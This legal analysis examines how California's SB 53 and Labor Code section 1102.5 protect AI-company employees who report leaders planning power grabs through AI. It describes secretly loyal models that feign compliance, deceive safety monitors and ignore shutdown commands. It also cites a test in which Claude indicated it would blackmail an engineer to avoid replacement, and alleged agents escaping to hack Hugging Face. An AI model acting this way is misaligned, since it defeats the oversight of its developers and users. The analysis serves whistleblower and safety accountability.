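By contrast, the state does not allege that an executive ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Unauthorized activity of that kind easily meets the requirement, although the harm would still have to be large enough. The same attack under an executive's close direction would not meet the requirement.

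The list of crimes is also short, omitting bribery, election fraud, unlawful surveillance and false imprisonment, all of which could help someone seize or keep power. It includes extortion, but extortion usually wouldn't cause enough injury or property damage to qualify as a catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee described a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4, told that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, indicated that it would blackmail him. An agent that blackmailed a company director might win its leader a decisive board vote without injuring anyone or destroying any property.

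### Whose control a secretly loyal model evades

A model with a secret loyalty hides whom it serves, but the definition requires it to evade the control of "its frontier developer or user". The company would argue that the model is under control because it does what the executive wants.

The Assembly committee's analysis supports that objection. It describes loss of control as a malfunction in which models cause harm "without the direct control of a human overseer". It discusses leaders who misuse AI separately, under systemic risks, and quotes a warning there that people who control powerful AI may use it to "suppress dissent" and spread propaganda for their own ends. The final definition does not list that risk, so a court could conclude that legislators had heard about it and chose to leave it out.

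Even so, the definition refers to the developer, not to an executive who controls the model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as the "person" who trained the model, and that person is normally a company. Whether the plan poses a "catastrophic risk" therefore depends on whether the executive had authority to act for the company.

If the board has given the chief executive full authority over training, a model that follows the chief executive's secret instructions has probably not evaded the developer's control. Even if the board doesn't know about the model's loyalty, the company has exercised its control through the officer it chose. But if the board has banned hidden instructions and required two independent approvals for each training run, and three executives forge the approvals, they are acting without authority. A resulting model that obeys them and ignores people entitled to direct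 it is a good example of a model evading its developer's control, even though it did not free itself.

Many real cases would fall between these examples. A founder may have broad formal authority and still break the company's safety rules, or persuade a weak board to approve a vague project. Board resolutions, access policies and training approvals would then be important evidence of who was entitled to control the model.

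The employee can also rely on the words "or user", an argument that doesn't depend on the company's internal rules. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to manage its power supply, and the model has a hidden instruction to obey the developer's chief executive during an emergency. The hospital's operators order the model to restore power, and it pretends to comply but doesn't. The model has evaded its user's control, whether or not the developer's board approved the instruction.

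The company would argue that a customer has only as much control as the developer provides, so a model that follows its design does not evade the customer's control. That argument works for a restriction that the customer knows about, such as a model's refusal to help with weapons. It is much weaker when the company has promised control and secretly withheld it, because "evade" commonly means to avoid by trickery. An employee who reports a secret loyalty can therefore probably best invoke the danger ground by pointing to the deception of the user.

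The loyalty must still create a risk of harm on the required scale. A chatbot that quietly favors an executive in political conversations might influence millions of people and still pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53. The same loyalty in a system that controls weapons or a power grid could meet the threshold, and an employee could report it without waiting for the model to disobey a customer.

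### When an executive's acts are the company's

The danger must come from "the frontier developer's activities", and the risk from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model. SB 53 has no special rule for when an executive's acts count as the developer's, so a court would probably begin with ordinary agency principles. Under those principles, a company is generally responsible for what its officers do within the scope of their work, including wrongful acts.

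A chief executive who orders a training run using the company's computers, staff and budget is almost certainly carrying out the developer's activities. The chief executive's private motive and the board's ignorance don't change that. The same should be true of a head of security who gives agents new permissions, because managing permissions is part of the job.

A founder's acts outside the company are not acts of the frontier developer. For example, the founder might personally rent computers and run another company's model on them. A founder who uses a majority of the voting shares to replace the board is acting as a shareholder, and this need not involve a model.

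A plan that involves the founder's other businesses is harder to assess. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in its test for whether a developer is large, but it does not treat an affiliate's activities as the developer's own. If a frontier developer gives its best model to the founder's robotics company, the robotics company's use of the model does not count as the developer's activity. But the developer did supply the model, and the word "deployment" probably covers that. An employee of the developer should therefore report the transfer as well as what the other business plans to do.

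The hardest case is an officer who betrays the company. The company could argue that executives who secretly trained a loyalty into its model were acting against its interests, so their acts were not its activities. A court might agree about the hidden training. But if the company then stores the model and offers it to customers, its normal business is spreading the danger. The employee can base the report on those activities without proving that the company authorized the loyalty. If the executives instead steal the weights and run them elsewhere, the employee's case is weaker and would rest on the company's part in developing the model or storing it badly.

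The company's two main defenses also conflict. If it argues that the executives had no authority, it supports the employee's claim that the model evaded the developer's control. If it argues that they had full authority, it practically concedes that their acts were the developer's activities, but the employee would then need to rely on a deceived user or on another of the listed kinds of conduct.

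### When federal officials take part

The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes a risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Suppose a developer sells a model to the military, which uses it in a lawful operation that kills more than 50 people. The danger ground does not protect an employee who considers the sale reckless and reports that risk.

The exclusion does not cover everything that involves a federal official. Secretly helping a chief executive take control of a defense system does not become lawful government activity just because the person helping works for a federal agency. The exclusion mentions only the federal government, so a plan involving a governor, a city police force or a foreign army still counts as a catastrophic risk if it meets the definition's other requirements.

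The case is harder if the developer has deceived the agency. Suppose the military uses a targeting model without knowing that the model would obey the developer's chief executive in a crisis. The company would argue that any deaths would result from a lawful military operation. The employee would answer that the risk comes from the hidden loyalty, which the military never agreed to, and that the military is the user whose control the model would evade. The employee has the stronger argument because the government's lawful activity did not create the hidden loyalty.

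The exclusion is hardest to apply when officials claim legal authority for a power grab. An agency head might sign an order giving a company's agents control of a communications network during an emergency, and lawyers might disagree about whether the order is valid. Whether the exclusion applies may depend on that dispute, which an AI engineer cannot settle. The employee's report should include any facts that cast doubt on the order, such as a missing approval or a false statement about the emergency.

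### A danger to public health or safety

Even if the plan poses a catastrophic risk, the company's activities must also pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from that risk. SB 53 does not define the phrase, but the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, uses nearly the same words. A California court interpreting SB 53 may find federal decisions on that wording persuasive, but it isn't bound by them.

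The leading federal case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003 she told a newspaper reporter and a congressional staff member that her force had too little money and too few officers to protect the public, and the government later dismissed her. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, treated her statements as a policy disagreement. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the MSPB had wrongly used the test for reports of gross mismanagement. A policy choice can also create a danger to the public, and the MSPB had to consider that danger separately.

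The court named three factors for deciding whether a danger is specific and substantial enough. The likelihood and imminence of the harm bear on whether the danger is specific, and the seriousness of its consequences bears on whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify.

When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, *Chambers v. DOI* (2010) showed how much protection depends on the wording of a report. The court protected Chambers's statement that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The statement identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened. The court did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for another $8 million, because she had not linked the figure to a specific danger. The MSPB eventually ordered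 the government to cancel her dismissal.

A warning that the chief executive is becoming too powerful and could use AI to take over the country resembles a complaint that an environmental agency isn't doing enough to protect the environment. The Federal Circuit, using an example from a Senate report, said that such a complaint would not be protected, but that a nuclear engineer's report that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be. A comparable report from an employee of the AI company might be that the company will deliver agents to a power grid operator next month, that the agents obey the chief executive over the operator, and that they ignored the operator's shutdown command in tests.

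The federal cases also help answer a likely company argument. The company may say that giving security work to agents, or restricting access to a model, is an ordinary management decision about which reasonable people can differ. Under the 2008 ruling, that description does not defeat a report of a danger resulting from the company's decision. In a case the Federal Circuit cited in 2010, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to give safety management to people without suitable training. Her detailed allegations were enough for the MSPB to hear the case. An employee who reports that a chief executive has replaced the staff who guard dangerous systems could make a similar argument.

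The federal test doesn't require past harm either. The court cited another case, in which a designer of body armor for soldiers was protected when he reported that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. Because the people in danger were soldiers, that case also suggests that "public" safety can include the safety of a particular group.

Timing is a greater obstacle. The 2008 decision repeated an earlier holding that the law does not protect reports of a danger "only potentially arising in the future." A California court could not apply that rule literally to SB 53, since a catastrophic risk is always a risk of future harm. The 2010 decision offers a better test, under which harm must be likely in the reasonably foreseeable future. An employee who reports a compromised model that the company is about to deploy could meet that test, but one who reports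 that an executive might control armies through a model two generations away probably couldn't, even though the possible harm is much greater.

The public-safety requirement is hardest to meet for a purely financial plan. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), a worker claimed that her employer had fired her for refusing to take part in fraudulent billing of New York City. The New York Court of Appeals held that fraudulent billing does not create "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". If a California court followed that reasoning, an employee who reported that agents were about to steal $1.1 billion from investors might establish a catastrophic risk and still have no protection on the danger ground.

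Requiring a property loss to endanger the public would not make the property threshold pointless, though the employee could reasonably object that the Legislature treated a loss of more than $1 billion as an alternative to mass casualties. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of electrical equipment could leave a city without power, and an employee could report it without predicting how many people would die. A court would probably protect that report and reject one about a theft that only makes investors poorer.

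Federal law separately protects federal employees who disclose an "abuse of authority", according to the MSPB's report *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*. SB 53 has no such protection. The MSPB defines an abuse of authority as an arbitrary or capricious exercise of power that harms someone's rights or brings personal gain or advantage to the official or to people the official prefers. The abuse does not have to be substantial or endanger anyone. This definition comes much closer to describing a leadership power grab than the danger ground does, but the California Legislature adopted only the language about danger.

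## Whether the plan breaks the Act's transparency duties

The transparency ground can protect a covered employee who reports a power grab, even one that endangers nobody. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the frontier developer "has violated" the Act. The Legislature added no further condition, so the violation doesn't have to be serious or threaten lives or property.

Suppose a company's published framework requires a safety committee to review any new model before the company uses it extensively. The chief executive skips the committee and has several thousand copies of the model plan how to replace the board. The danger ground would not protect an employee who reported this, because no one could be hurt. But the company has violated the Act by failing to comply with its own framework, and a covered employee can report that violation to the Attorney General.

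What the employee reports in such a case is the skipped review. The plan against the board may explain why the chief executive skipped it, but the plan doesn't itself violate the Act. An employee therefore has to find a transparency duty that the leaders broke along the way. These are the main candidates:

| Duty | Whom it binds | How a power grab might breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Every frontier developer | Telling the state that nobody can alter a model alone, when an executive has done so |
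| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Claiming that a committee approved a model it never saw |
| Write, publish and comply with a framework | Large frontier developers | Giving executives access that the framework forbids |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Secretly dropping a rule that requires two approvals |
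| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new frontier model | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | Leaving out a risk assessment that found hidden behavior |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Withholding an assessment of a model that executives keep for themselves |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Concealing that a model deceived the company's monitors |

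The duties in the table mostly concern frontier models, so a plan that uses a smaller model could breach few of them even if it falls within the danger ground.

### False and misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code contains two bans. The first applies to every frontier developer, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about how much catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. The second forbids large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The statute applies the first ban to "a frontier developer", although LawAI describes it as binding only large developers. Employees of smaller frontier developers can therefore also report a breach of it.

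The first ban depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds and list of incidents. For example, a company could falsely tell a hospital group that its model takes orders only from the hospital's staff. That statement is probably about catastrophic risk if the model runs the power supply, but probably not if it writes letters to patients.

The second ban is more useful against a bloodless power grab because the statement only has to concern the framework. Suppose a framework says an outside auditor will check executives' access to unreleased models. The company falsely announces that the audit took place, and two executives have been using their access to prepare for a fight with shareholders. The announcement violates the Act even though nobody could die as a result.

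The Act doesn't define "materially". In other areas of law, such as securities fraud, a fact is generally material if a reasonable person would consider it important when making a decision. By that standard, a false claim that a committee met is material, but a wrong date for a meeting that did happen is not.

Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company must satisfy both conditions. If a chief executive said that the monitoring worked and sincerely believed it, but had ignored three warnings that someone had switched it off, the statement was made in good faith but may not have been reasonable.

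The exception is harder to apply when the person who writes the statement knows less than the chief executive. A communications officer might honestly write that no single person can change how a model is trained, unaware that the chief executive is doing so. The bans apply to the developer, and courts usually treat what a chief executive knows as known to the company, so the officer's honest belief probably wouldn't protect the company. The company could more easily dispute this if the chief executive was acting against its interests.

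According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If a company gave that assurance about a test of dangerous capabilities and knew it was untrue, it could hardly deny that the statement concerned its management of catastrophic risk. An employee could likewise report a leader who claims constant oversight after assigning the overseers to another job.

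### Silence, and assurances given in private

An executive who says nothing about a secret loyalty has not made a false statement. Both bans apply only to a "statement", and the Act imposes no general duty to disclose everything that matters.

Withholding information can still violate the Act in two situations. The first is a half-truth, which the word "misleading" covers. A company might truthfully announce that it tested a model for deception and found none, without disclosing that the chief executive had removed every test that mentioned the chief executive. The second is an omission from a document that the Act requires. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report does not comply if it omits an assessment's finding that the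 model hid its instructions from users in a way that could lead to catastrophe.

The Act requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. If executives keep a model entirely to themselves, the company doesn't have to publish a report. The Act therefore requires the least public disclosure about power grabs that rely on covert internal use.

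The Act requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing. An executive who holds back an unfavorable assessment puts the company in breach. If nobody assessed the model, there is nothing to summarize, and the employee would have to argue instead that the company ignored the part of its framework on internal use.

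A private assurance to a regulator can violate the Act's bans on misleading statements. The Act forbids a developer to "make" such a statement, although LawAI refers to companies "publishing" them. The California Legislature wrote "clearly and conspicuously publish" elsewhere in the same section when it meant publication. A lie told to the Attorney General in a closed meeting is therefore covered if it concerns catastrophic risk or, for a large developer, its compliance with its framework. The wording could also cover a lie to the company's own board, but a court might regard that as a conversation within the developer and not a statement by the developer.

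Companies do give regulators assurances of this sort. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta described a year and a half of investigation into OpenAI's restructuring plans, including extensive negotiations. He said the state had secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized", along with a commitment to stay in California.

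If a company lied about its existing safeguards during negotiations like these, it could violate the Act. A commitment to put safety first is harder to use as evidence of a violation, because it is very general and a promise about the future is usually false only if the speaker never meant to keep it. An employee who knows that executives already intended to bypass the safety committee when they made the promise has a stronger report than one who knows only that they bypassed it a year later. Breaking a commitment to a regulator isn't in itself a breach of the Act, though it may break other laws.

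### The duty to follow the framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics listed in the Act, but the Act sets almost no minimum standard for those approaches. Ziosi describes the law as relying on companies to design appropriate practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and says California still has to choose how detailed the frameworks should be.

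A company can violate this duty by leaving out a required topic or by ignoring what it wrote, but not merely by writing something weak. Four of the topics are most likely to matter in a power grab.

One relevant requirement concerns the review of risks and safeguards before a company deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The Act doesn't define extensive use. Two executives who ask a model for advice now and then are probably not using it extensively, but they should count as doing so if they have it running ten thousand agents. The amount of work the model does is a better measure than the number of people giving it orders, because the work creates the risk. If the framework sets its own threshold for a review, a court would probably start there.

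The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The reference to internal parties is the closest the Act comes to mentioning a disloyal insider. Training a secret loyalty into a model modifies its weights, and copying the model to an executive's private server transfers them. Whether either is unauthorized depends on who had authority over the model. Whether a secretly loyal model has evaded its developer's control depends on the same question.

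The meaning of "unreleased" could also be disputed. It probably refers to weights that the company hasn't made available for download, which would include those of a model that customers use through the company's own servers. If it referred only to models that haven't launched, an executive could avoid the rule by waiting until after launch to alter a model.

The framework must also cover internal governance, meaning the practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of the framework. If a framework gives the head of safety the power to stop a training run, a chief executive who orders staff to ignore the head of safety has caused a breach. Replacing the head of safety with a friend probably isn't a breach unless the framework requires the board to approve the appointment. An employee may find the replacement more alarming, but only the order to staff is clearly reportable on this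 ground.

The last is catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes the risk that a model will circumvent "oversight mechanisms". A model that hides its loyalty from the company's monitors does that. An executive who disables the monitors fits less well, because the wording describes something a model does. However, that wording follows the word "including", so a company may also commit itself to controls on human misuse. If it has, disabling the monitors could breach that commitment.

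Companies sometimes put more in their frameworks than the Act requires. A framework might forbid executives to use unreleased models for political campaigns. The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a company that ignored the campaign rule could argue that the rule was never legally part of the framework. That argument would be weak if the company had published the rule in the same document without marking it as separate. The Act requires the company to comply with its framework, and neither staff nor the public can be expected to work out which sentences the company privately regards as optional.

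### What companies have written

By the end of September 2025, before the Act took effect, five leading developers had published frameworks that show the kind of promises an employee might be able to use. None of these frameworks listed a power grab by the company's own leaders among the risks it addressed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was the most explicit about the chief executive's role. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, and a board committee oversaw the process. The chief executive could therefore hear the group's advice and reject it without breaking the framework, but would probably have broken it by keeping a covered model from the group or hiding a decision from the board committee.

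The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed insider threats directly but would not have helped much. It required security for the company's most capable models to withstand basic insider threats. It expressly excluded sophisticated insiders, including people with access to the systems that process model weights, so it didn't promise protection against executives with such access.

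Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 could have helped the executives. It focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and its measures for the most dangerous models included restricting access to a small number of experts. Two executives who locked everyone else out of a new model could have presented that as compliance. An employee would have needed evidence that the executives weren't the experts the framework referred to, or that they were using the model for something other than research and safety.

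Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 addressed models that might undermine human control, and added harmful manipulation, the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, as a capability to watch for. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a standard test. Neither approach is aimed at a model that is honest about everything except one executive. Such a model could easily pass a general honesty test, because the test would be unlikely to include questions about that executive.

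Companies revise these documents often, and only the version in force at the time of the events can show a breach. The employee also has to check the right document. In December 2025, for instance, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Act, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the policy might not breach the framework.

The duty to follow a framework also depends on the company's size. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That count may be out of date. An employee who knows how much computing a training run used may know better than any outsider whether the framework has become legally binding.

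### When the wording is ambiguous

The first public dispute over a framework under the Act concerned an ambiguous sentence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had ignored its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides.

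OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. At that level, the framework called for safeguards designed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report published with the model, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin,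 general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the dispute shows how much an ambiguous framework helps the company that wrote it, even when the company isn't hiding anything. Leaders who wanted to hide something could exploit this further by leaving a rule vague, interpreting it narrowly when it got in the way, and publishing the interpretation at the same time as the decision that depended on it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release, but the Act doesn't require this.

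The Midas Project, a watchdog, could compare only public documents, but an employee may have seen how the company applied the same sentence to earlier models. If staff had always treated the safeguards as mandatory, and the chief executive started calling the sentence ambiguous only when the safeguards became inconvenient, that history would be good evidence of a breach. It might also show that a public statement of compliance was misleading.

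### Charters, constitutions and model specifications

Companies make their clearest promises about power in other documents. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to avoiding uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

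OpenAI's leaders have since repeated the theme. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an article on the company's website in which chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". If leaders at some company published a sentence like that while training a model to serve only themselves, it would be insincere, and employees might regard it as the company's worst lie. It still probably wouldn't violate the Act, because it expresses a general belief and doesn't mention catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework.

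A similar problem arises if executives secretly train a version of the model that ignores the company's published constitution. The company has then misled its customers about what they are using, but to be protected on the transparency ground, the employee must connect that deception to one of the two bans or to the framework. The connection exists if the framework lists the constitution as a safeguard against loss of control. It may also exist if the company has told the public that the constitution prevents catastrophic misuse, since that is a statement about managing catastrophic risk. Without such a connection, the deception may still violate consumer-protection law.

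A document's title also doesn't settle whether it is part of a company's frontier AI framework. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing rogue behavior by its models and said that it would lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Breaking that promise would breach the Act's framework duty only if the disclosure document were part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework.

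### Leaders who change the rules first

The Act does not stop a large developer from weakening its framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval.

Suppose a company's framework requires two people from different departments to approve every training run. On 1 March the chief executive removes the rule, and on 2 March orders a run that makes a model loyal to the chief executive. The company publishes the new framework on 31 March. If the change took effect on 1 March, the run did not breach the two-person rule, even though the published framework still included that rule until 31 March.

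Even then, the employee may have something to report. The framework must cover how the company revisits and updates it. If the framework allows only the board to make changes, a chief executive who makes one alone has breached it. The published justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so giving "faster research" as the reason for removing the rule could be materially false. If a spokesperson assured a journalist on 10 March that two people approve every run, that was false at the time.

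Publishing the change would also alert safety staff, rival shareholders and the Attorney General that someone has removed a check, at a time when the leaders want to avoid attention. If they don't publish it within 30 days, they violate the Act. Their most likely defense is that the change is immaterial, since the Act doesn't define a material modification. But removing the only rule that prevents one person from altering a model alone ought to qualify under any sensible definition.

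Redactions can also help leaders conceal a breach. A company may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It would probably redact rules about who can access a model's weights, because publishing them could help an attacker. The company's duty to follow its framework should still cover the redacted text, since only the published copy is redacted. A covered employee who has seen the full version may be one of the few people able to recognize a breach.

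Leaders could also add a clause to the framework that lets the chief executive override every other control, and then redact it. Using the override would then comply with the framework. But the company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. Describing that clause as "technical security details" would itself be misleading. The company must also keep the unredacted text for five years, and an employee who discovers that someone has destroyed it can report a violation.

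### Incidents that the company must report

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. LawAI points out that if employees are protected when they report a company's failure to report an incident, they are in effect protected when they report the incident itself.

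Most power grabs will not involve such an incident until late, if at all, because three of the four kinds require actual harm. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI may not have had to report any of those events to Cal OES unless some of them injured someone or fell under another of the four kinds.

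The kind of incident that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer. A secretly loyal model that sends false reports to the company's safety monitors could qualify if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If executives arranged the deception, whether it was aimed at the developer depends, again, on their authority to act for the company.

The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so leaders could benefit from not looking. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on behalf of four nonprofit groups, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July attack on Hugging Face until days after it happened. A company whose monitors are switched off may take much longer. But a chief executive who ordered the deception knew about it from the start, and if that knowledge counts as the company's, the 15 days began then.

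An employee may have trouble finding out whether the company has filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. LawAI suggests that this exemption gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed one. If a company refuses to tell even the people who investigated the incident, that is some indication that it hasn't filed a report, though a lawyer would want more evidence.

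The state may eventually accept some reports made under federal rules instead. The Act allows Cal OES to designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, and a company can then choose to follow it. A company that falls short of that standard still violates the Act, so the choice doesn't remove the employee's protection.

### Penalties, and enforcement so far

The Act sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only against a large frontier developer. The penalty applies if the developer makes a banned statement or fails to publish or transmit a required document, report an incident, or comply with the framework.

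A large developer has revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. That is unlikely to deter someone who expects to gain control of the company. The company also pays the penalty, rather than the executives personally, so the other shareholders would bear part of the cost. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so one false sentence repeated in ten documents might count as one violation or ten.

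If the founders of a smaller developer lie about a catastrophic risk, a covered employee can report the lie even though the Attorney General can't collect the Act's penalty from the founders or the company. The state might use its unfair-competition law instead, since the California Legislature left remedies under existing law in place. Retaliating against the employee carries a separate and much smaller penalty, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation, though the employee can also sue the company.

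As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a penalty under the Act. The Midas Project's claim about OpenAI was a public allegation, and the group could not seek the Act's penalty itself. Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The state based its November suit on older laws and, according to International Business Times UK, asked for $2,500 per violation. Reuters called it the first state suit over the cyberattacks, and the Associated Press reports that the Attorney General calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

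It makes some sense for the state to sue under the older unfair-competition law, even though the Act's maximum penalty is 400 times larger. The state can challenge a misleading statement about ordinary security without proving that it concerned catastrophic risk or a framework. The state's suit may therefore establish what counts as a deceptive safety promise without settling what the Act's two bans mean. The nonprofit groups' suit, which also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies, relies on the same law and seeks court orders.

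Enforcement may increase. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the Attorney General plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law, which it had opposed.

An employee doesn't need to wait for the state to sue, because protection doesn't depend on it. Without court decisions, nobody can be sure how a judge would read a vague framework. The safest report on this ground quotes the relevant sentence from the company's published framework, gives the framework's version and date, and describes what the leaders did that contradicts that sentence.

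## Whether the plan breaks some other law

The general-law ground comes from section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which sets no minimum amount of harm. FindLaw's text of the section covers violations of state and federal statutes and of local, state and federal rules. A plan that could kill at most 40 people poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53, but murder is a crime regardless of the number of victims. Repaying one employee for a $500 donation to a Senate candidate is also illegal, and section 1102.5 gives an employee who reports it the same protection as one who reports a planned coup.

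Courts sometimes treat a new, specific statute as replacing an older, general one. Section 1107.1(j) prevents that by stating that SB 53's employee protections do not "impair or limit" section 1102.5. So if an executive's assistant learns that the chief executive skipped a safety review required by the company's framework, the assistant can still report it as a violation of a state statute.

Section 1102.5 is broader than SB 53 in several respects. SB 53's danger ground covers only the developer's own activities, but section 1102.5 also covers reports about violations by co-workers or third parties, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to California employment law. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a founder who hacks a rival from a private server at home. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone it believes "may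 disclose" a violation. If a chief executive fires a security engineer after hearing that the engineer has called a lawyer, the engineer may have a claim without having reported anything. That case is less clear under SB 53, which forbids retaliation "for disclosing".

LawAI criticizes SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' relatives, since both spouses in a Bay Area household often work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills that gap by barring employers from punishing an employee for a relative's protected report. A 2023 bill, SB 497, made the most recent amendment to the section, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. The bill also created a presumption of retaliation, in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity. The presumption appears to cover reports under section 1102.5 but not reports protected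 only by SB 53, which is in a separate chapter.

An engineer who is unsure whether an order is illegal has better protection for reporting it than for refusing it. An employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe there is one, but the rule on refusals applies to an activity that "would result in" a violation. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court read those words to require that the activity would actually have broken the law.

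Section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets remains a problem for anyone who hands over technical documents. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives some help by making a person immune from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity would defeat a lawsuit over the secret, but it does not expressly forbid the company to fire the person.

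### Common steps and the laws they may break

No statute makes a leadership power grab illegal as such, so an employee has to identify a step in the plan that breaks a particular law. The table lists likely steps and, for each, the fact that would turn a suspicion into a reportable violation. Section numbers without "U.S.C." (the United States Code) refer to California codes.

| Step | Statutes | What the employee would need to have seen |
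|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 18 U.S.C. 1030; Penal Code 502 | Agents entering another organization's systems without permission |
| Bribing an official | 18 U.S.C. 201; Penal Code 67 | An offer of something valuable in return for an official act |
| Bribing a company director | Penal Code 641.3 | A secret payment of more than $250 for using the director's position |
| Extortion | 18 U.S.C. 1951; Penal Code 518 and 519 | A threat, such as exposing a secret, tied to a demand |
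| Unlawful surveillance | 18 U.S.C. 2511; Penal Code 632 | Interception of other people's messages, or recording of a confidential call without everyone's consent |
| Breaking campaign-finance law | 52 U.S.C. 30118 and 30122 | The company giving a federal candidate free use of its agents, or repaying staff for donations |
| Deceiving investors | 15 U.S.C. 78j(b); Corporations Code 25401 | A false or misleading statement to people buying or selling shares, and evidence that the speaker knew the truth |
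| Deceiving customers | Business and Professions Code 17200 | A claim about whom the model serves that its training contradicts |
| Diverting charitable assets | 26 U.S.C. 4958; Corporations Code 5233 | A charity transferring something to an insider, or an insider's business, for less than it is worth |
| Forging company records | Corporations Code 2255 | Minutes or approvals altered with intent to defraud |
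| Lying to a federal agency | 18 U.S.C. 1001 | A statement that the speaker knew was false, on a matter important to the agency |
| Seditious conspiracy | 18 U.S.C. 2384 | At least two people agreeing to use force against the federal government's authority |

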